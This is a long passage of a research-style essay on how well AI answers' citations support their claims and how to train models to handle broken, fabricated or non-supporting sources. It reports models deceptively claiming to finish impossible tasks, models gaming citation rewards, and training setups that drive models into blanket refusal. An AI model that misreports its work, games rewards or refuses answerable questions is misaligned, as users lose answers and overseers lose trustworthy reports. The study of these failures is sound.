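Once [7] opens, the model can compare the page with the claim, but it needs a definition of support that different readers would apply in the same way. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition that many later studies adopted. A statement is *attributable to identified sources* if a typical listener would agree that, "according to" the source, the statement is true. By this definition, the county's survey report supports the arsenic claim, but the nitrate survey doesn't.

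The listener interprets the statement in context. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot discussing George Harrison's first solo album writes that "he was 25 years old". The claim to test is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A page with his date of birth and the album's release date supports that claim, although the reader has to calculate his age.

In other cases it is less clear whether the source supports the claim, because people can reasonably disagree about how much background knowledge to assume. For example, a page might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model might write that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the page supports the claim only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

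The standard doesn't cover whether the source is credible, which needs a separate check. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) combines both checks by splitting chatbot answers into small units, comparing each with the cited evidence, and recording whether the supporting source is credible.

### Splitting, finding and judging

The usual test has three steps:

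1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Ask a person or a model whether those passages imply the claim.

Splitting a sentence into claims matters because a source may support only some of them. "In 2019, 31% of 420 sampled wells exceeded the arsenic limit, mostly in the north of the county" makes at least three claims, and the cited report might support all but the last. This is *partial support*, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide it. Language models split text fairly reliably. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a doctor checked 330 statements that GPT-4 had extracted from medical answers. All 330 were in the answers, and GPT-4 had missed only six others.

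Evidence is harder to find when it is scattered. The number of wells might be in the report's methods section and the percentage in a table ten pages later. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested a search tool on claims whose evidence took up one, two or three sentences, and its scores fell by at least 12 percentage points with each extra sentence. A checker that reads only the best-matching sentence will therefore mark some sound citations as non-supporting.

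### Citation recall and precision

To score a whole answer, researchers combine the individual verdicts into two numbers. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave exact rules for both in a benchmark called ALCE:

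- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, taken together, imply it. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support it without help.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

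A hypothetical answer has three sentences and four citations. Source [1] is the county's 2019 arsenic survey, [2] is the nitrate survey, and [3] is a 2009 arsenic survey that found 18% of wells above the limit.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2019, 31% of 420 sampled wells exceeded the arsenic limit. | [1][2] | 1 | [1]: 1, [2]: 0 |
| The share had risen by 13 percentage points since 2009. | [1][3] | 1 | [1]: 1, [3]: 1 |
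| Most of the contaminated wells were over 50 metres deep. | None | 0 | None to score |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/4 (75%). Both citations in the second sentence count because only the two surveys together support the 13-point rise.

Other rules give different results for the same answer. In SourceCheckup, built by Wu and colleagues, a statement passes if any single source in the answer supports it, even one cited for a different sentence. The second sentence would then fail because it needs two sources. If the 2019 survey lists the depths of the wells, the third would pass and the score would still be 67%, though for a different pair of sentences.

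Under ALCE's rule, if the second sentence cited two copies of the 2009 survey, both would count as irrelevant, because if either were removed, the other would still support the sentence.

### Errors by automatic judges

Having people make every judgement is slow, so most audits use a model instead. ALCE used one trained to decide whether one passage implies another. It matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. It could answer only yes or no, so it couldn't recognise partial support. SourceCheckup's judge, GPT-4, agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources. The doctors agreed with each other less often on average, so some of the disagreement probably comes from unclear cases.

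A judge that is 88% accurate can still give misleading results when most citations are good. Suppose that sources support 90 of 100 claims, and that the judge is wrong 12% of the time in each direction. It passes about 79 of the supported claims and one of the unsupported ones, so the score is 80% instead of 90%. Of the 20 claims it fails, 11 are supported. A model should therefore reread the source before telling a user that an author has miscited it.

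Choosing answers by their automatic scores makes the scores less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score. On one set of questions, this raised the automatic score from 75.3 to 83.9, but human judges' scores rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. About half of the apparent gain was real, and developers who use support scores as training rewards could see similarly inflated gains.

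### What audits of AI answers have found

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the source of the earlier finding that citations fully supported only 51.5% of AI search engines' sentences. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four engines in early 2023 and had people judge the answers. They also found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. ALCE's results from the same year were similar, with ChatGPT's recall at 74% on factual questions and 51% on open-ended ones.

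Those systems are long out of date, but it is still useful to know that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied text from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. In ALCE, returning only the top search result with a citation to itself earned almost perfect citation scores. Evaluations therefore need to pair support scores with a measure of whether the answer is useful.

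Newer systems are much better at finding pages than at citing them accurately. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write reports. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for six of the models:

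| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column probably understates support. The judge scored each sentence against one source at a time, so a sentence that needed two sources would fail twice. It also counted "uncertain" as a failure. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the test applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant to cover only some of them. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the study describes. For every model, the share of queries that produced a cited report is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model may have answered only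 30.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant sources hardly changed. They think the amount of material overwhelmed the models. Scoring one source at a time could also explain some of the fall, because a model that has read more pages may combine several in one sentence, which no single page fully supports.

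Medical answers have similar problems. For SourceCheckup, GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on two medical websites and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in the published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, that between 50% and 90% of models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported. These models are also old, and SourceCheckup is lenient about which source may support a statement.

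### Good evidence with inadequate quotations

An unsupported claim might have no evidence behind it, or the model might have read the evidence and cited too little of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues separated these two problems in *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026). They gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to follow every claim with an exact supporting quotation.

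A program checked that the quotations were genuine, and a judge model decided whether they supported every part of the claim. For partly supported claims with unsupported details, the judge then searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence. The table gives shares of each model's claims:

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support, including evidence found later |
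|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately but usually quoted too little to support the whole claim. For example, it advised low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the 12 weeks. Of its 401 claims with inadequate quotations, 347 included a detail missing from the quotation. Another 40 were stronger than the quotation, such as saying "must" where the quotation said "should". A few applied a finding to too many people or presented an association as a cause.

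In the wells example, the quotation might contain the 31% but not the number of wells, which is on another page of the same report. The model should add a second quotation and need not lower its confidence in the claim. Instructions can help. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that quotations must support every point, most of them improved, though a gap remained.

The judge's verdicts on quotations agreed well with those of two human annotators on 70 cases, though both annotators were study authors. The last column depends on the same judge to find the evidence and decide whether it was sufficient. The questions were also easy in one respect, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the guidelines. Even a fully supported medical claim can be wrong, since a guideline can be out of date.

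### How well Wikipedia's sources support it

Human writers also leave claims unsupported, and models learn from their text. Walden and colleagues split 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into about 50,000 claims from the introductions and 100,000 from the main text. They checked the main-text claims against the cited sources that anyone can open online. Wikipedia doesn't require citations in introductions, so they checked those claims against the main text.

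The cited sources that opened didn't support 26.5% of the claims in the main text. The main text didn't support 19.3% of the claims in the introductions, often because a date or place of birth appeared nowhere else in the article. Readers couldn't trace 82% of the introduction claims to an outside source because the supporting sentences in the main text had no citations.

These figures don't mean that a quarter of Wikipedia is wrong, because some of the missing evidence is probably in books and paywalled articles that the researchers couldn't check. Editors also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, so the source for a sentence may be attached to a different sentence. GPT-4o-mini made the judgements. In an earlier trial on 160 claims, it agreed with people only moderately, which was about as well as they agreed with each other.

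The result strengthens the argument for attaching the relevant passage, because even if developers kept every Wikipedia footnote in the training text, many claims would appear next to sources that don't contain them.

### Citations that support a claim the model got elsewhere

A citation can support a claim even if the model didn't use the source to write it. Suppose a model produces the 31% figure from its training data, then attaches a search result that contains the same number. A reader can check the figure against that page, but the citation doesn't show where the model got it.

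In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *faithful* if the source was among the documents the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

The distinction matters if the county later withdraws its report, because the model should then lose only the confidence it got from the report. Post-rationalisation can also lead a model to count the report twice, once from memory and once from the search.

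Systems that write first and search afterwards can't produce faithful citations, and their citations often don't support the answer. In one test, ChatGPT answered ALCE's factual questions from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passages. The answers were nearly as accurate as those ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages, but citation recall was 27%, compared with 74%.

If a model writes the text and citations together, nobody can tell from the answer whether they are faithful, so researchers have to change the sources and see what happens. One test is to alter the relevant fact. If someone edits the county's report to read 24% and the model still writes 31% and cites the report, the figure came from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues describe this test but ran a different one:

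1. The model answers a question from several retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of another document.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

The added words, such as "Emperor penguin", are usually too short to be evidence, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words without considering what the document says about them. Command R+, a Cohere model built for answering from documents, cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document.

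This is the origin of the often repeated claim that 57% of AI citations are unfaithful. It is easy to get that impression from the paper's abstract, which says "up to 57% of the citations". But the figure is the highest of three results for one 2024 model, and it comes from tests with documents that the researchers had altered to mislead the model. It also counts only cases in which the model repeated its original statement. It doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, or how often they are fabricated or don't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues also cite a figure of 57%, as the top of a range of citation hallucination rates, but they credit it to a different paper, on fabricated references.

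A replication found much lower rates. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, with four sets of questions. The model followed the added words in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead.

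The 14.0% comes from the same collection of questions as the 57%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those in which the model didn't repeat its statement, but that explains only part of the difference. The chosen words reappeared in at least 60% of answers even when nobody had added them to a document, so counting only answers that contained them would raise 14% to about 23% at most. The citation format may matter more. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop the good source to cite the passage with the added words, while Command R+ could cite both.

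Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control in which the model answers again without the added words. Why this matters is clearest for passages that the first answer already cited for another sentence. With the added words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, which looks like severe post-rationalisation. But without the added words, it cited them 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited.

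Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may have answered from memory, or it may have followed the instruction to answer from the passages. The researchers didn't read the cases to see how often the model was following the instruction. The results are good evidence that citations can depend more on a passage's wording than on its meaning, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory.

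Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on one set of questions. The experiment could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 points, and the agents had to work from five fixed passages although they had been trained to search for themselves. But the result is unsurprising, because the training didn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer was correct.

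## Training the behaviour: examples, rewards and results

Rewarding correct answers didn't improve the citation habits of the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested. To change those habits, developers need training examples in which citations are missing or broken, and a reward that depends on how the model responds to them.

### Building the examples

A developer can start with claims that are known to be true or false and have working citations, then damage the citations in controlled ways. The developer has to determine whether each claim is true without relying on the cited source, because a source can support a false claim. The claims could be about invented counties, like those in the proposed pretraining experiment, or they could be real claims that later, better measurements have settled.

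False claims take more care to create. If the developer changes 31% to 13%, the survey report contradicts the sentence, so every false claim made this way has a citation that doesn't support it. The developer also needs some false claims whose sources support them, such as a figure from the report of a laboratory whose instrument read too low.

Most kinds of damage are small edits to the text or to what the model's tools return:

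- For a dangling marker, delete the reference list and keep the [7].
- For a dead link, make the browsing tool return a 404, and supply an archived copy in some of the examples.
- For a paywalled source, return a 403 but leave the catalogue record in place.
- For changed content, put the 2024 results at the address that used to hold the 2019 ones.
- For a garbled reference, alter a surname or the year.
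- For a fabricated citation, invent an article and make every catalogue search come back empty.
- For a non-supporting citation, substitute the nitrate survey, or an arsenic survey with a different figure.
- For a retracted source, add a notice that gives the reason.

Dangling markers, dead links, paywalls, changed pages and garbled references should appear with true and false claims at the same rate, because by default they aren't evidence for or against the claim. Fabricated and non-supporting citations should appear more often with false claims than with true ones. Their rates should match those in the wells example or, for real claims, come from documents that somebody has checked.

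The developer should also make several versions of each claim, so that the model can't learn which subjects go with which answers. All versions of a claim should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the model could repeat an answer during testing that it learned from another version.

### The desired answers

*Abstain-R1* trains a model on unanswerable questions with answers that first decline to guess and then name the missing information (*Abstain-R1* (2026) makes some of these questions by altering answerable mathematics problems). A failed citation needs a slightly different pattern, because the model can often still use the claim. This table gives a possible answer for each version of the wells sentence, with the probabilities from the earlier calculation:

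| Version | Desired answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting source | "The county's survey found 130 of 420 wells above the limit, which is 31%." | 0.90 |
| No citation, in a stripped text | "This copy has lost its references, so I can't tell where the 31% came from." | 0.70 |
| Dangling marker | "The text cites [7], but this copy has no reference list. The publisher's version may have one." | 0.70 |
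| Dead link, known to be real | "The report was once at this address, but I can't find a readable copy. The 31% is unchecked, not discredited." | 0.70 |
| Dead or fabricated, unclear | "The link fails and I found no trace of the report. It may have moved, or it may not exist." | 0.56 |
| Paywalled source | "The journal lists this survey, but I can't open it, so I haven't confirmed the 31%." | 0.70 |
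| Changed content | "The page now has the 2024 results. The 31% may come from an earlier version." | 0.70 |
| Garbled reference | "The reference has the wrong year. The 2019 report that matches it does give 31%." | 0.90 |
| Source on another subject | "Source [7] measured nitrate, so it can't confirm a figure for arsenic." | 0.54 |
| Contradicting source | "Source [7] lists 55 of 420 wells, which is 13%, not 31%." | 0.16 |
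| Fabricated citation | "That journal issue has no such article. I'd want another source before using the 31%." | 0.28 |
| Retracted source | "The journal retracted this survey for faulty measurements, so its 31% is unreliable." | Depends on the reason |

The wording should vary between examples, or the model may learn a stock phrase instead of a judgement.

### If every damaged citation sits on a false claim

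In the easiest dataset to build, true claims have citations that support them and false claims have failed citations. A model can get a perfect score on this data by answering "true" when the citation works and "false" when it doesn't, without reading the claim or distinguishing a dead link from an invented article.

On the original 1,000 wells claims, the same model would reject 280 true claims because their citations had failed and accept 45 false ones because their sources supported them. It would be wrong about 325 claims in total, compared with 300 if it accepted every claim.

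*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) shows that a model can go badly wrong when its training answers don't depend on the evidence. Yin trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise when the evidence for a causal claim is too weak, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The test prompts told the model to act on an analysis without asking it to evaluate the claim. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of the 40 unsound cases, while wrongful refusals fell from 8.9% to 1.1% of the 281 sound ones.

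Yin then ran the same training with the answers shuffled among the claims. The resulting model refused 91.1% of the sound claims. Shuffling the answers is a cruder fault than pairing damaged citations with false claims, but both can teach a model to reject claims without weighing the evidence.

Yin's positive result should be treated with some caution. AI models rated the main outcomes, and Yin didn't record which ones. Fine-tuning alone reached 100%, so the experiment couldn't measure what reinforcement learning added. The trained model learned when to decline, but it almost never checked a number by recalculating it before deciding.

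### Scoring a stated probability

If the model gives a probability that a claim is true, the developer can score it with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between that probability and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.70 scores (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.70² = 0.49 if it is false.

This score rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a fraction p of some group of claims is true and the model gives each of them the probability q. Its average score is:

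> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty that remains after the model has seen the citation, so the model can't change it. The second term is the square of the model's error and is zero only if q equals p.

Three policies show what this means for the wells. The first ignores citations and always answers 0.70. The second gives the correct probability for each kind of citation (0.90, 0.70, 0.44 or 0.28). The third answers 0.90 if the source supports the claim and 0.10 after any failure. For dead links, which fall on 175 true claims and 75 false ones, the third policy's squared errors add up to 175 × 0.81 + 75 × 0.01 = 142.5. The other totals follow in the same way:

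| Citation | True claims | False claims | Always 0.70 | Correct probabilities | 0.10 after any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports | 420 | 45 | 59.9 | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| Dead link | 175 | 75 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 142.5 |
| Non-supporting | 70 | 90 | 50.4 | 39.4 | 57.6 |
| Fabricated | 35 | 90 | 47.3 | 25.2 | 29.3 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 210.0 | 157.7 | 270.0 |
| Average per claim | | | 0.210 | 0.158 | 0.270 |

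Blanket scepticism is therefore worse than ignoring citations. Nearly all the extra penalty comes from dead links, where the total is 90 higher than it would be with the correct probability. For fabricated citations, an answer of 0.10 is only slightly too low and does better than 0.70. The model that learned the shortcut does worst because it answers only 1 or 0 and is wrong 325 times, giving an average penalty of 0.325.

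In reinforcement learning, the reward can be the negative of the Brier score. The developer needs to know only whether each claim is true, and doesn't have to work out the 0.28 probability in advance, because the model can learn it from how often claims with fabricated citations turn out to be true. Because the model learns from these frequencies, the mixture of training documents matters a great deal. A model trained only on documents in which 70% of cited claims are true would give probabilities that are too high in a less accurate genre and too low in a more accurate one, so the mixture should include several genres that the model can tell apart.

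### Rewarding a model for admitting that something is missing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the closest example of this training in a widely used model. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some tasks the browsing tool was switched off or returned errors, and in others OpenAI had removed something the task depended on, such as an image.

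OpenAI then measured how often the model misrepresented what it had done, compared with o3, its previous reasoning model:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Correct abstention on AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training. The last is a much broader collection of unanswerable questions, where the gain was only nine percentage points. The training seems to have worked well on the failures it covered but only weakly on others, though the two models differ in many other ways. The card has no direct measure of how often GPT-5 refused questions it could have answered. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its accuracy without web access was 55%, against 54% for o3, so it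 probably lost few correct answers by refusing.

OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking covers the same kinds of deception and adds a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The improvement may not have been steady. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, publishes an essay in which Claude writes that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples in an external test. This second-hand figure from an AI-written essay deserves little weight.

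*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also gives a reason to train this behaviour deliberately. It assembles 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Some are ordinary mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted the background, much as a scraper deletes a reference list.

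Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. They often invented the missing information and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The 2025 paper *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* similarly reports that reasoning models had internal signs of whether a problem was solvable but didn't act on them, and it proposes a way to improve their abstention. In the same way, models that could find flawed statistics in a review then relied on them in a chat.

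Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the training stages of one model family, Tülu 3. Later training generally improved abstention, but not for questions with missing context, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made abstention worse. Under such a reward, a model can gain from a lucky guess but never from saying that a figure is missing. The models are now old, and the answers were graded by an automatic judge that was 88% accurate, but the incentive is the same for any model trained this way.

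### Fine-tuning on defective documents

Several teams have trained models on bad evidence. In *RbFT*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 questions and replaced some of the documents retrieved for them with defective ones. A defective document could be on the right topic without containing the answer, be on an unrelated topic, or give a false answer that another model had written into it. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models both to label each document's defect and to answer the question anyway.

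After training, the Llama model's share of exactly correct answers rose from 11.4% to 31.9% when every document was defective. It also rose with undamaged search results, from 43.8% to 48.4%, so the training didn't make the model disregard good documents. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions, because the training and test questions came from the same three collections.

The most useful result for citations comes from comparing training on each task alone with training on both. When the model had only false documents to read, it scored 22.7% after learning to label defects, 30.3% after learning to answer despite them, and 33.8% after learning both. Teaching a model to spot a bad source evidently isn't enough; it also needs practice at writing an answer with the bad source in front of it. But Tu and colleagues tested only the defects used in training, and the model always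 had to answer, so it couldn't learn to say that the evidence was missing.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, left the detection to someone else. They put a label of high, medium or low credibility on each document in the prompt, then fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples whose answers explained how the labels mattered. The training labels reflected only how relevant a document was to the question. In the tests, some labels also reflected age or the reliability of the source, and the benefit carried over:

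| Model, with labels in the prompt | Outdated documents | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, no extra training | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| The same model, trained without labels | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| The same model, trained with labels | 82.6% | 44.2% |

Keeping low-credibility documents with their labels worked better than removing them, because some contained useful information. A developer could do the same for citations by having a link checker label each source as live, archived, blocked or untraceable, and training the model to weigh those labels.

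The labels in this experiment were mostly right, but real labels may not be. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility without human labels by checking how well documents agree with one another. This method would wrongly rate copies of one false report as credible, because they agree perfectly.

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024), Song, Sim and colleagues trained models to cite properly and to refuse when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. Their method, Trust-Align, uses 19,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair either gives the correct claims with supporting citations or correctly refuses. The other contains a mistake that a fine-tuned model had made, such as an unsupported citation, a redundant one or an unnecessary refusal. Training on such pairs, called *direct preference optimisation*, makes the preferred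 answer more likely relative to the other.

LLaMA-3-8B, trained with Song and colleagues' method, had a combined score for citation recall and precision of 88.3 on ALCE's factual questions, compared with 66.1 for FRONT, an earlier training method. When Song and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model answered every question, even when the documents did not contain the answer.

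However, judging by the published scores, the trained LLaMA-3-8B answered only about 68% of the answerable questions, while the FRONT version answered almost all of them. A smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, answered 89% of the answerable questions, but by the same calculation it also answered about 58% of the unanswerable ones. On ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data, the citations were again better than FRONT's, but LLaMA-3-8B answered only 16% of the questions, although about 31% were answerable.

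Trust-Align also trains models to refuse whenever the documents lack the answer, even when they could answer correctly without them. Applied to claims with dead links, this would produce blanket scepticism, which is not what the wells example calls for. The same method could work if the preferred answers kept the claim and qualified the citation.

### Paying for abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward a refusal directly, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent that received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When the agent started without fine-tuning, an abstention reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. An untrained agent is probably wrong so often that refusing earns more reward than answering from the start, and it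 never learns to search.

Fixed rewards did less harm after initial fine-tuning on good searches. A reward of 0.60 raised *precision*, the share of attempted answers that were correct, from 56% to 75%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55% to 44%.

Zhang and colleagues then made the reward for refusing depend on the question. They estimated p, the agent's chance of answering correctly, and set the basic reward for refusing at 1 − p^γ, where γ is what they called the "courage" factor. At γ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if p is above 0.5. At γ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.25. They also reduced the reward for refusing when the agent refused more than expected. At γ = 0.2, the agent made far fewer errors, with a precision of 66%, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell by only about two points, to 53%.

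Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the agent without prior fine-tuning refused 52% of test questions, while the fine-tuned one refused only 2%. The fine-tuned agent may have hardly ever tried refusing, so the reward had almost no refusals to reinforce. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found models that never refused. It addresses this by taking failed attempts, replacing the final answer with a refusal, and adding the result to the training data. The wrong answer earns −1 and the refusal 0. A developer could do the same with answers that cite a page the model could not open.

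### Paying for citations

Most of the citation rewards are used with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to fill in missing citations. The model reads a passage from a paper, searches a catalogue and picks a work to cite. It makes eight attempts at each passage and earns a reward only when it picks the work that the paper's author cited. Because it must choose a work it has retrieved, it can't invent one. However, it earns the reward for matching the author's choice even if that source doesn't support the passage, and earns nothing for picking a better one. A model trained this way should therefore present its choice as a suggestion, not as the original citation.

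Other rewards grade a whole report. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a question into small steps and rewards an agent for supporting each step with a correct citation and for connecting the steps to its answer. The paper reports that this did better than rewarding the answer alone on several search benchmarks, discouraged shortcuts, and carried over to open-ended research. This suggests that Khan and Bhuyan's null result came from the reward rather than from a general limit of reinforcement learning.

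### Rules for sources that a system wrote for itself

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improves an AI agent's instructions without changing its parameters. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 answers questions and another grades the answers. Both copies' instructions start out empty, and an update program rewrites the two sets in turn. The system trained on 20 questions from a benchmark of financial questions that need web research, and was tested on 100 others.

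The rules that emerged for answering are close to what a careful researcher would do:

1. List the figures that the answer needs before searching.
2. Record each figure as it appears on a page, together with the page. A search result's title doesn't count as having read it.
3. If a page won't load, look for the same information in another form, such as a press release.
4. Cite only pages whose text the search returned, and label any other figure as an unverified estimate or leave it out.
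5. Before calling a figure unverified, look again through the pages already retrieved.

The last rule guards against excessive doubt, which most instructions about checking sources leave out.

The grader's instructions separate a "reliability defect" from a "traceability gap", a distinction the system arrived at without anyone supplying a rule. An arsenic figure that rests on a forum post has a reliability defect. An answer that cites the county's own report, but whose file didn't load, has a traceability gap. It can still get 7 or 8 out of 10 if its figures are plausible and consistent.

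To test the grader, Gao and colleagues built 78 pairs of answers in which the worse one had more citations. The grader preferred the better answer 67.9% of the time with empty instructions and 75.0% with the learned ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers' scores rose from 92.8 to 96.5. An AI judge supplied these scores and decided which answer in each pair was better, and no human checked its judgments. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the rules made the agent withhold good figures. The rules work only while they are in the prompt, though a developer could fine-tune a model on answers written with them.

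This table compares the methods on the points that matter most for failed citations:

| Method | Failures in training | Carry-over to other failures | Effect on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Broken tools, missing inputs, impossible tasks | Small gain on AbstentionBench | Little sign of a cost |
| Tu and colleagues | Unhelpful, irrelevant and false documents | Not tested | More correct answers; no option to refuse |
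| Pan and colleagues | Irrelevant documents, with labels | Yes, to outdated and fake documents with labels | Refusals not measured |
| Song and colleagues | Missing answers and bad citations | Tested on new questions, not new failures | LLaMA-3-8B answered about 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Searches that didn't lead to a correct answer | Not tested | Correct answers fell from 55% to 53% |
| Yin | Weak evidence for causal claims | Not tested on citations | Wrongful refusals fell from 8.9% to 1.1% |
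| Gao and colleagues | Poorly sourced financial answers | Not tested | Not measured |

None of these papers trained a model on the full range of dead, fabricated, garbled and retracted citations, or rewarded a model for giving the right probability that the claim was true in each case.

### Rewards that backfire

The simplest mistake is to reward the number of citations. An answer that cites the county's survey once earns one point, and the same answer with four nitrate surveys added earns five. Rewarding precision removes the incentive to add them, but a model can then raise its score by adding a citation only to its safest sentence. Also rewarding recall prevents this, but the reward still has to depend on whether the answer is useful. Otherwise, the model can copy a page and cite it.

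Combined rewards can hide the same problem. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on citation recall and precision, and 40% on format. If both parts run from 0 to 1, a perfectly formatted answer whose citations support nothing gets 0.40, which is more than the 0.30 for an answer with a support score of 0.5 and a format score of 0. The judge's lenient instructions also allow a statement to count as partially supported when a small part of it contradicts the source. In the wells sentence, that part might be the 31%.

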